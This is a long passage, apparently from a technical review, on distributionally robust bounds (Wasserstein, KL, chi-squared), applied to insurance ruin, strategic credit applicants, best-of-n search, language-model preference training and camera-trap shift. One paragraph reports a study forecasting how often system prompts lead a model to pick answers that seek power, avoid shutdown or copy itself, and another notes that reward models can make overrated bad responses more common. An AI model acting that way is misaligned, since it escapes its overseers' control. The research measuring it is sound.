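| 2 | 13.1 | 0.63% |
| 3 | infinite | 100% |
| Infinity | infinite | 100% |

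The W2 bound is much lower than the W1 bound, although the W2 radius is about twice as large. At these radii, both budgets allow for the same large claims, but the W1 budget also lets the adversary move far more of the paths that end with a low reserve. When capital is already very large, doubling it halves the W1 bound and quarters the W2 bound, as with any distant failure set, while the true ruin probability falls by a factor of about 4.6.

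If the tail index were 1.5, the claims would have an average of 3 but infinite variance, and of the three distances only W1 would be finite. The insurer would also need a different starting model, because the Brownian approximation uses m₂, which would be infinite. With an index of 1 or less, even the average claim would be infinite, and so would every Wasserstein distance of order 1 or more.

If an insurer's model misses rare, very large claims, the budget should therefore have a finite order, low enough that claim size raised to that power has a finite average. The insurer should choose the order from evidence about the largest claims, not by which is easiest to compute. Birghila and colleagues likewise find, in an application to Danish fire insurance claims, that the choice of distance strongly affects bounds on the tail.

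### Is a bound ten times too high worth having?

Tang and Yang (2023) object in *Worst-case moments under partial ambiguity* that worst-case methods in insurance and finance are often overly conservative. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) proves a version of this for Wasserstein balls and shows that the excess conservatism is greatest when the nominal model has a light tail.

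For this insurer, however, the light-tailed model is wrong, so a bound that stayed close to it would have missed the danger. Blanchet and Murthy consider their bound conservative but "of the correct order of magnitude", and note that insurers facing uncertain models already raise premiums or capital by a factor of 3 or 4, which some call a "hysteria factor". The W2 calculation gives a similar increase based on a stated assumption.

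How much the bound helps depends on how rare ruin has to be:

| Highest acceptable ruin probability | Capital, Brownian model | Capital, reference value | Capital, W2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 70 | about 63 | about 200 |
| 0.1% | about 93 | about 195 | more than 500 |

At 1%, the Brownian model gives about the right capital and the W2 bound gives about three times too much, although the reference value is least reliable when capital is this low. At 0.1%, the Brownian model gives less than half of what the insurer needs. The W2 bound is still more than two and a half times too high, but that error doesn't raise the insurer's risk of failure.

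A more serious objection is that the insurer already simulates the claims process to estimate the radius, so it could just count how many of the simulated reserves reach zero. If the data contain too few large claims for that count to be reliable, they also contain too few to estimate a W2 radius.

The bound is more useful when the radius comes from another source. Blanchet and Murthy suggest using capital requirements that the insurer and its regulator negotiated in the past. For each one, the insurer finds the radius at which exactly that much capital would have been necessary, then picks a radius from the resulting range. *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models* (Henkes, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) studies rules that set the capital buffer directly from a statistic of past observations.

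## Applicants who adapt to a credit-scoring rule

Unlike the insurer's imaginary adversary, loan applicants really do change their inputs. Each applicant acts alone, pays for their own changes and cares only about their own loan. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this in *Strategic Classification* as a game between "Jury" and "Contestant". In their opening example, a school admits pupils partly by how many books their parents own, so parents can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with unread books.

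In the lending version, the lender publishes a rule f that gives each set of features x either +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). The applicant, who knows the rule, then switches to the features y that maximize

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x to y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than refusal, so an applicant moves only if the cheapest route to acceptance costs less than 2. Anyone the lender would accept anyway stays put.

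The lender wants the decision to be right for the applicant's original features, so a failure here means accepting someone who would otherwise have been refused. Let P be the distribution of applicants whose original features would lead to refusal, and let the failure set A contain all the features that the lender accepts. If acceptance brings a gain g and each unit of distance costs k, an applicant moves when D is less than g/k. Ignoring ties at exactly that distance, the failure rate is therefore

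P(D ≤ g/k)

which is the worst-case rate under W-infinity with a radius of g/k.

### Selfish applicants and the W1 adversary

Suppose the lender accepts scores of 600 or more, and the original scores of the other applicants are spread evenly between 400 and 600. A loan is worth 60 euros to each of them, and each extra point costs 2 euros. Nobody will raise their score by more than 30 points, so the applicants who start above 570 get loans and the rest don't try. The failure rate is 15%.

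The W1 adversary would move exactly the same people. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, its reach is 1/λ. An applicant who gains 1 from the loan and gives up λ per unit of distance has the same reach. Here, a point costs the applicant 1/30 of the loan's value, so the reach is 30 points.

The matching W1 radius is the applicants' average spending, converted into points. The 15% who move climb 15 points on average, so the average over all applicants is 2.25 points, or 4.50 euros. A W1 radius of 2.25, a W2 radius of 6.7 and a W-infinity radius of 30 all give a worst-case failure rate of 15%. The applicants' new distribution reaches that rate in all three balls, even though they did not coordinate.

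The three budgets give different answers once the population changes. Suppose 1% of next year's applicants are at each point near the threshold, up from 0.5%. Everyone within 30 points still finds it worthwhile to raise their score, so the failure rate doubles to 30%. The old W1 radius of 2.25 would give a worst case of only 21%. That limit would hold for a single saboteur with a fixed amount to spend, but each new applicant spends their own money. The W-infinity radius stays correct because it depends only on the value of a loan and the cost of a point.

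The lender can respond by raising the threshold to 630. Only applicants who started above 600 can reach it profitably, so the lender accepts the people it originally wanted. But these good applicants are worse off, since someone who started just above 600 has to spend almost the full value of the loan to get it. A W1 adversary with a radius of 2.25 would still get 6.2% of the applicants who started below 600 over the new threshold, by moving fewer people further.

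Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind is close to optimal for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the extra cost of having the new features instead of the old ones. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule, which only has to beat nearby rules.

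### A few applicants with much more to gain

Now suppose 1% of the applicants below 600 want a larger loan, worth 300 euros to them, and have the same spread of scores as the others. They will raise their scores by up to 150 points, so 75% of them succeed, compared with 15% of the rest. The overall failure rate rises only to 15.6%.

The lender also records how large a loan each person wants, and applicants don't change this to improve their scores. We can therefore set the distance between applicants who want different loans to infinity, as with images that have different labels. The radii that just cover the new shift are:

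| Budget | Fitted radius | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 2.79 points | 16.7% |
| W2 | 10.0 points | 19.6% |
| W-infinity | 150 points | 75% |

The W-infinity bound is far too loose here, as it was when the largest 1% of inputs rose by 5. The applicants still have individual budgets rather than a shared one, but those budgets differ in size. A lender who knows the gains can use a limit of 30 points for small loans and 150 for large ones, which gives exactly 15.6%. A lender who knows only that at most 1% of applicants will climb more than 30 points can use the fuller version of Strassen's theorem, which gives 15% + 1% = 16%. Both figures are lower than the W1 bound.

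If the lender ignores loan size and compares only the scores, the W-infinity distance drops from 150 to 31.2 points, and the bound is again exactly 15.6%. The best coupling replaces each large move with a chain of smaller ones, as it did for the 40 cm parcel. It moves everyone above 568.8 to the threshold and everyone else by at most 1.2 points.

### How strongly applicants react to a new rule

Lenders often retrain their rules on recent applicants, who then adapt to the new rule. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study this loop in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a high predicted risk of default leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also places adversarial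 attacks under that heading.

Let θ be the list of numbers that define a rule, and P_θ the distribution of applicants that the lender sees when using it. Perdomo and colleagues call the response ε-sensitive if, for every pair of rules θ and θ′,

W1(P_θ, P_θ′) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the Euclidean distance between the rules. This condition involves no adversary. It caps how much the applicants change when the rule changes slightly.

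Using order 1 makes the condition much easier to meet. In the earlier example, the applicants have equal gains, and 0.5% of them are at each point on both sides of the threshold. If the threshold rises from 600 to 601, most of those who climbed to 600 now climb to 601. But those between 570 and 571 give up, so they end up about 30 points lower than under the old rule.

| Rise in threshold | W1 | W2 | W-infinity |
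|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.3 | 2.1 | 30 |
| 0.01 points | 0.003 | 0.2 | 30 |

Only the W1 distance shrinks in proportion to the change in the rule, so only order 1 gives a finite ε.

### When retraining settles down

At each round, the lender picks the rule θ that minimizes the average loss on the applicant data that resulted from the previous rule. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β per unit of change in either the rule or the applicant's data, and that the loss has upward curvature of at least γ in θ.

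Suppose two lenders start with rules a distance t apart. Their applicants then differ by at most εt in W1, so the average gradients differ by at most βεt. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two retrained rules are at most βεt/γ apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the rules by at most εβ/γ. If

ε < γ/β

the distance shrinks to zero, and retraining settles on a single stable rule. The proof needs only the average move, because a gradient that changes by at most β per unit of distance can't change by more, on average, than β times the average move.

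Perdomo and colleagues show that the condition can't be relaxed in general. Suppose the rule is a single number θ, the outcome is always 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. Then β = γ, and each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0, θ goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2 when ε = 0.5, but goes to 1, 3, 7 and grows without limit when ε = 2.

A stable rule is the best one for the applicants it produces, but another rule might do better on its own applicants. The stable rule and the best such alternative are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This does not bound the failure rate directly, because a count of failures jumps at the threshold and so has no finite L. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) brings back the worst case by placing a ball around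 each P_θ and retraining on the most damaging points in it.

### Do the simulated borrowers move together?

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 borrowers from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. Of the ten features, borrowers could change three: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. The lender used logistic regression, which gives each borrower a risk score θ·x, a weighted sum of the features. Each borrower chose new features x′ to minimize

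θ·x′ + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε)

The solution is to change the three features by −εθ_S, where θ_S contains their weights. This change doesn't depend on x, so it is the same for every borrower. It is the padding shift with three features instead of one. Two rules θ and θ′ therefore produce populations that are exactly ε‖θ_S − θ′_S‖ apart under W1, W2 and W-infinity, so the simulation can't give a reason to prefer one order over another.

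The borrowers move together because the benefit of a lower risk score has no threshold. Lowering the score by one unit is worth as much to someone with an excellent score as to someone close to being refused, so people who don't need a better score and people with no hope of a loan move too.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when ε was large. The theorem's condition was very conservative. With the penalty that Perdomo and colleagues added to the loss, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the guarantee held only for ε below about 0.027. Of the four values they plotted (0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000), only 0.01 is below that limit. In a version with only two features, retraining still settled at ε = 25 but oscillated at ε = 100.

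Retraining can be much less reliable when people differ in how costly they find manipulation. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a population in which a random half found manipulation ten times as costly as the other half did. Once people responded to the first rule, its average squared error was 4,198. Retraining lowered the error to 1,491 and then raised it to 4,215, and the rule was still oscillating after a thousand rounds. A rule designed from the start to account for people's responses had an error of 6.86.

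### How far people in Kenya moved

Björkegren and colleagues also measured how people responded in practice. In Nairobi, 1,557 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders in Kenya do to score borrowers. In some weeks the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. In later weeks it paid them more if their phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's.

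The change in behaviour was roughly proportional to the payment, though people responded less to penalties. The easier a behaviour was to change on average, the more it varied between people, almost in proportion. Björkegren and colleagues therefore give each person a single factor for ease of manipulation, which multiplies all of their responses. In this model, people facing the same rule all move in the same direction but by different distances. Someone at the 90th percentile finds manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

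That is a modest spread. If ease of manipulation followed a lognormal distribution with the same spread, the root-mean-square move would be only 4% longer than the average move, and the longest of 1,557 moves would be about 2.3 times the average. Suppose the applicants between 400 and 600 respond like this and climb 30 points on average, whatever their starting score. Then 15% of them reach 600, and the fitted budgets give:

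| Budget | Fitted radius | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 30 points | 55% |
| W2 | at most 31 points | at most 42% |
| W-infinity | at most 69 points | at most 35% |

W-infinity fits these responses best, as it did the padding shift, because almost everyone moves and nobody moves very far.

The longest move is the weakest assumption in this calculation. W-infinity would lose its advantage over W1 if anyone climbed more than about 3.7 times the average. Björkegren and colleagues leave the top 5% of values off their plot of the unexplained differences between people. A lender could exempt those 5% of people from the limit. If the others follow the lognormal pattern, a limit of 45 points covers them, and the bound is 23% + 5% = 28% however far the exempt people climb.

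The study's estimates also provide a metric, in which making one extra call costs as much as sending about 3.7 extra texts, and changing the average length of one's calls is extremely costly. A lender probably can't learn these costs from a questionnaire, because costs inferred from hypothetical questions equate one call with only about 1.2 texts (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix).

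Whether people change their behaviour in the same direction also depends on whether they know the rule. When the app kept it secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes went the way the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. Publishing the standard rule raised its prediction error by 23%. A published rule that accounted for manipulation had an error only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's.

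### Advice from chatbots, and people who give up

Applicants may increasingly ask a language model what to change. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advise 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings, including loan applications. The models were not given the decision rule. On average, their advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response did, and GPT-5's advice raised them more in two settings.

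In the theoretical model, everyone who faces a logistic rule divides their effort between the features in the same way, so the three orders agree, as they do for Perdomo's borrowers. The language models' advice spread effort more evenly across features and varied more from person to person. The average results support using the theoretical model to predict the average shift, but they don't give the longest move, which a W-infinity radius has to cover. The simulated people followed the advice exactly, which real applicants may not do.

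People may also misjudge how much each feature counts, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. User studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) support this. The misplaced effort can hurt or help the lender.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and small probabilities. Some applicants in the model give up on changes that would benefit them, and others change more than they need to. Both errors matter to a lender who has raised the threshold from 600 to 630. If applicants feel costs twice as strongly as gains, they will climb only 15 points, so a threshold of 615 would have been enough, and the lender wrongly refuses everyone who started between 600 and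 615. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence.

Overshooting the threshold makes the fitted budgets looser. If everyone who climbs to the original threshold of 600 continues to 610, the failure rate remains 15%, but the W-infinity radius rises from 30 to 40 and its worst-case rate rises to 20%. The W1 radius rises from 2.25 to 3.75, which gives a worst-case rate of 19%.

All these applicants act for themselves, but one person can control many applications. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a single day. Such a fraudster has a pooled budget, and can abandon the accounts that are far from approval and focus on those that are close.

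## A search that picks inputs instead of changing them

Unlike loan applicants, who change their own features, an automated tester can raise the failure rate without changing any input. It draws many inputs from the nominal distribution P and submits only the one closest to failure. Training on a flawed reward can affect a language model in much the same way. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes such training as moving probability towards the responses that a learned reward model scores highly. The language model could already produce all of these responses, but training makes the bad ones that the reward model overrates more common.

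### The best of a thousand draws

In the normal example, an input fails if it is above 4.753, which happens once in a million draws. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs and submits the largest. That input fails if any of the 1,000 fails, so the failure rate is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1000, or about 0.1%.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average. Selecting the largest only shifts probability upwards, so the W1 distance from P is the difference between the two means, 3.24. The W2 distance is about 3.31. The W-infinity distance is infinite. Very low inputs almost disappear, because the largest draw is very low only if all 1,000 are, and the lower an input starts, the further a coupling must raise it, without limit.

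A W1 ball with a radius of 3.24 allows a failure rate of 75%, since its adversary can move every input above −0.67 to 4.753. The bound is also loose for small searches. The best of ten draws fails once in 100,000 times, but its W1 distance from P is 1.54, and a ball of that radius allows a failure rate of 41%.

A limit on the density ratio, the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an input, works much better. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution that this kind of search produces. If F is the probability that one draw scores no higher than x, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower, the best of n draws is x with probability

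Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹)

The first factor is the original probability of x. The second is a sum of n terms, none greater than 1, so the density ratio is at most n. The failure rate is therefore at most nP(A), or 0.1% for 1,000 draws. This holds however the tester scores the inputs, because the submitted input can fail only if at least one of the n draws fails.

### Averages and caps on the density ratio

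The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the selected inputs. For a continuous score the ratio is nUⁿ⁻¹, where U is the share of P that scores below the selected input. The natural logarithm of U averages −1/n after selection, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

For 1,000 draws, the formula gives 5.91. Beirami and colleagues prove that when the outcomes are discrete, the formula is only an upper bound. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, however many answers the search draws. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, because each one is very improbable. If no response has a probability above one in a trillion, the error for 1,000 draws is at most about two millionths.

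Each budget in the table is just large enough to include the best of 1,000 draws. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (density ratio − 1)² over P.

| Budget | Fitted radius | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| W-infinity | infinite | 100% |
| Total variation | 0.992 | 99% |
| W1 | 3.24 | 75% |
| W2 | 3.31 | 62% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 5.91 | 48% |
| Chi-squared | 499 | 2.2% |
| Largest density ratio | 1,000 | 0.1% |

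The Kullback–Leibler bound is loose even though the divergence measures reweighting. It limits an average, so an adversary can multiply the probability of failing inputs by about 480,000 while roughly halving the probability of everything else. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio of new to old probability, so the same concentration uses far more of the budget. A cap on the ratio rules it out. These three limits differ in the same way as W1, W2 and W-infinity, but they apply to changes in probability instead of distances moved.

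A trained policy has no fixed number of draws, but its density ratio to the original model can still be capped. Beirami and colleagues give the standard solution for a policy that maximizes its reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. This solution multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the density ratio is at most e^(R/β), which is about 1,000 when R is 6.9 times β.

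Stronger selection also brings diminishing benefits. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n draws beats a fresh draw with probability at most n/(n + 1). Going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws raises that limit only from 99.90% to 99.99%. But if the reward model scores failures highest, the same increase raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%.

### Inputs that never occurred before

Density ratios fail when inputs take new values, as with the jumps that the insurer's model lacked. Suppose the owner of the sorting machine records only whole-centimetre lengths in the trial month, and new packing then makes every parcel 0.1 cm longer. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences are then infinite, and the total variation distance is 1. Any budget on these measures that is large enough to include this shift also allows every parcel to jam the machine. The W-infinity distance is only 0.1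 cm, and a budget of that size gives a worst-case rate of 0.2% for the sample of 1,000 parcels, which is exactly the rate after the change.

The contrast is less extreme when the inputs have a smooth distribution. If every standard normal input rises by 0.1, the density ratio at x is e^(0.1x − 0.005), which is about 1.6 at the failure threshold and grows without limit as x increases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.005, and the worst-case failure rate in a ball of that size is 0.087%. This is lower than the W1 and W2 bounds for the same shift, but about 500 times the actual rate after the shift, 1.6 in a million.

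### Selecting first, then altering

Some agents do both. Suppose a tester draws n inputs, picks one and may move it by at most δ. The result can fail only if at least one of the draws was within δ of failure, so

failure rate ≤ n × P(D ≤ δ)

With 1,000 draws and δ = 0.1, this is 0.16%. The bound is the same whichever of the two steps comes first. It needs a limit on both the number of draws and the distance moved, and neither limit can replace the other.

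Combining selection with movement is more dangerous when the tester can share the movement budget between submissions. Movement alone, with a W1 budget of 0.1, gives a failure rate of 3.9%, and selecting the best of 1,000 inputs alone gives 0.1%. Selecting first and then moving the submitted inputs by an average of 0.1 gives about 12%. The rate is higher because selection reduces a typical input's distance from failure from 4.75 to about 1.5, so the same budget is enough to move many more inputs over the threshold.

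### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

The bound nP(A) requires the nominal failure rate, which a small test can't measure if failures are very rare. A test of a thousand prompts will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears in the test.

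They then extrapolate from the worst prompts. Let p(n) be the probability of the behaviour that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that −log(−log p(n)) often rises linearly with log n, so they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred produces the behaviour with probability 0.01%, and the worst in a thousand with probability 1%. The logarithm of the probability has halved, from −9.2 to −4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in n, the probability reaches 10% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 32% for the worst in 100,000.

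In one experiment, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, for assistants with different jobs and personalities. The same model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of the bad answer among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the tested prompts. When no test prompt had pushed the probability above one half, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

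They also forecast how many system prompts would make the bad answer the more likely one, which is a failure rate in the sense of P(A). The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. An error in P(A) changes nP(A) by the same factor, so a bound of 0.1% could really be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may differ from what a model does in open-ended work.

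The forecasts assume that prompts in testing and in later use come from the same distribution. They account for a larger number of draws, but not for users who write new kinds of prompts. An optimizer that rewrites prompts can search outside that distribution, but Jones and colleagues point out that it may find failures too rare to matter in practice, and miss others if it searches over the wrong kinds of changes.

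### Reweighting and movement in preference training

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Users' preferences may differ from those of the people who judged the training pairs. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists differences between annotators, selection bias and drift over time as causes of this mismatch.

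*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) compares two robust versions of DPO. The Kullback–Leibler version reweights the training pairs but can't add or alter any. Each pair's weight is proportional to e^(loss/τ), so pairs that the model handles badly count for more, and a smaller τ strengthens this effect. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input, using the same first-order W2 formula that Bai and colleagues use for images.

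For their largest comparison, they generated ten responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept the best and worst as a pair. They then tested the trained models on six public benchmarks. These are the scores for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | DPO | Kullback–Leibler | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
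| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The Kullback–Leibler version did clearly better on two benchmarks, and the methods scored almost the same on the others. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the two robust versions had closer scores. Xu and colleagues didn't run the Wasserstein version on their 8-billion-parameter model because it needs a second gradient calculation, which takes more computing power.

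*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) makes a similar comparison with REBEL, a method that trains a model to match the difference in reward between two responses. Sahu and Wells trained on one set of prompts and tested on a separate set of human-judged pairs. A "win" means that training made the model favour the preferred response more strongly.

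| Method | Wins, 1 billion parameters | Wins, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 73.8% ± 1.5 | 75.0% ± 1.4 |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1% ± 1.4 | 76.9% ± 1.2 |
| Kullback–Leibler REBEL | 76.4% ± 1.3 | 77.3% ± 1.1 |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3% ± 1.2 | 78.0% ± 1.1 |

The Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler versions differ by at most 0.4 points, well within the margins of error. Chi-squared REBEL scored highest, but its lead over the Kullback–Leibler version is also within those margins.

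These results don't show which budget describes a change in preferences. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a small model on preferences that gave a weight of 0.9 to expressing fear and 0.1 to expressing anger, then tested it as the weights shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO got worse, while both robust versions held up. But this shift changes which response wins, not the texts themselves. Since either response in a pair could have won during training, the shift is a reweighting with finite density ratios. The Wasserstein penalty covers small changes to the texts with the winner held fixed, so it probably succeeded here because it limits overfitting in general.

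Other work separates these changes. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects against new prompts with a total variation ball, which allows a limited fraction of the prompts to be replaced with any others. *TPO* (2026) sets separate budgets for changes in prompts and in preferences, and criticizes earlier methods for not covering both together with shifts between groups of users.

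### How far apart are two texts?

Xu and colleagues define their Wasserstein ball for a general metric, and only the program specifies a particular distance. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words numbered from a fixed list. A loss has no gradient with respect to these whole numbers, so the program takes the gradient at the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of continuous values. In effect, the distance between two texts is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, compared position by position.

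Most points in the embedding space correspond to no text, so a very small move from one token's embedding usually ends at a point that no user could type. The exact W2 adversary could use its pooled budget to replace whole words in a few texts, but the penalty uses only the slope of the loss at the original text, which may poorly predict the loss after a word is replaced.

The program also doesn't fix a radius. To reduce noise in small batches, Xu and colleagues replace the root-mean-square slope with the mean squared slope. They justify this by treating the second as an upper bound on the first, which is true only when the mean squared slope is at least 1. To first order, a penalty of ρ times the squared slope equals what an attacker gains after subtracting 1/(4ρ) for each unit of squared distance. With their setting of ρ = 0.005, the deduction is 50 per unit, and the attacker moves each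 text by 0.01 times its slope. The distance therefore changes as the model trains.

A small enough move changes the model's probabilities only slightly, because they vary continuously with the embeddings, but the right response may be different. "Delete the old backups" and "Delete the only backups" differ by one word, but a good assistant should treat them very differently. If their embeddings are close, penalizing the model for reacting to small moves could make it worse at telling them apart. The measured distance can also be large when the request is the same. For example, putting "please" at the start of a long request shifts every later token by one position. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that "the transport cost may not reflect human similarity".

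### Moving the rewards instead of the texts

Wang and colleagues don't need a distance between texts because they place the Wasserstein ball around the reward model. For each prompt, they list the reward of every possible response and measure how far the true rewards could be from the learned ones. The adversary can change only the rewards of the responses the policy chooses from.

The order of the Wasserstein distance makes no difference here. The learned reward model gives a single list of scores, so there is only one coupling between it and any alternative. If the alternative is a distribution over lists within δ, its average list is also within δ under every order, and the policy's expected reward depends only on that average. Moving a few lists a long way under a pooled budget gives no advantage, because each move changes the average only in proportion to its probability.

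Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and the adversary may change these rewards by a total of 0.5. The policy that maximizes its worst-case reward picks each response half the time, even though the first has the higher learned reward. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the worst-case regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward under the same changes. The resulting policy picks the first response 70% of the time.

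The regret method increases the reward budget as the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model grows, on the grounds that the reward model is less reliable for responses that were rare in its training data. The tests used a separate "gold" reward model as a proxy for true quality. The regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods and 0.79 for the policy that maximizes its worst-case reward.

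## Wildlife cameras moved to new sites

Inputs can also change when no tester, attacker or applicant changes them. Ecologists photograph wild animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Classifiers that identify the species in these photos often do worse when the cameras are at new sites. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a study of alerts from such cameras, calls this a persistent difficulty and describes camera-trap images as a reference case of distribution shift.

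### How much worse is a new site?

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes iWildCam, a set of 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps in several countries. The photographs are sorted into 182 classes, and about a third of them are in the class "empty". The classifier trains on photographs from 243 of the cameras and is tested on photographs taken by the same cameras on other days and by the other 80 cameras.

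| Photographs | Failure rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sites, validation set | 17.5% | 48.8 |
| Known sites, test set | 24.3% | 47.0 |
| 32 new sites, validation set | 37.3% | 37.4 |
| 48 new sites, test set | 28.4% | 31.0 |

Macro F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 100 that weights every species equally, however rare. It fell by a third between the two test sets, while the failure rate rose by only 4.1 percentage points. The two groups of new sites differ by 8.9 points, partly because they have different shares of empty photographs. The size of the shift therefore depends heavily on which sites the cameras move to next.

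The rise was larger in a study of 47,279 photographs from Parks Canada, cited in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), where the best classifier failed on 4.4% of images at its training sites and 31.3% at new ones. A fixed camera always photographs the same background, and classifiers learn to use it as a clue. Testing at the training sites therefore gives a nominal failure rate that is too low.

Images from a camera that stays in place also drift over time. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 camera traps for at least six months each. Vegetation, light and weather changed the backgrounds, and the mix of animals changed as well.

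### A little change everywhere, or a few new photographs

An ageing sensor makes every photograph slightly darker. Every input moves a little, as in the padding shift, so a small W-infinity radius covers the change. If a new species arrives, or someone moves one camera in a fleet of a hundred, most photographs stay the same and a few become entirely different.

Total variation distance, the smallest fraction of inputs that one must replace, suits this second kind of change:

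TV(P, Q) = minimum over couplings of the probability that x ≠ y

The distance also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set. If the distance is at most ρ, the worst-case failure rate is P(A) + ρ, capped at 1. The adversary can move up to ρ of the probability from inputs that pass to inputs that fail, however far apart they are.

Jeon and colleagues measure changes in the species mix this way, except that their figure is twice the total variation distance. They divide each camera's photographs into intervals of about a month, add up the absolute changes in each species' share from one interval to the next, and average the totals. One camera scored 0.77, which means that on average about 39% of its photographs would need a different label to match the next interval's mix. Another scored 0.12, which corresponds to 6%.

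Neither measure can handle both kinds of change. Harel and Mannor (2012) point out in *The Perturbed Variation* that total variation distance is too sensitive to small moves. If a sensor makes every photograph one shade darker, the distance is close to 1, much as it was when an extra 0.1 cm was added to parcels recorded in whole centimetres.

Wasserstein distances have the opposite problem if the metric puts photographs with different labels infinitely far apart, as in the attacks on image classifiers. Any change in the species mix, even one photograph in a thousand, then makes W1, W2 and W-infinity infinite. That metric suits an attacker who can't change labels, but not a forest where the species mix changes.

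### One limit on distance, another on numbers

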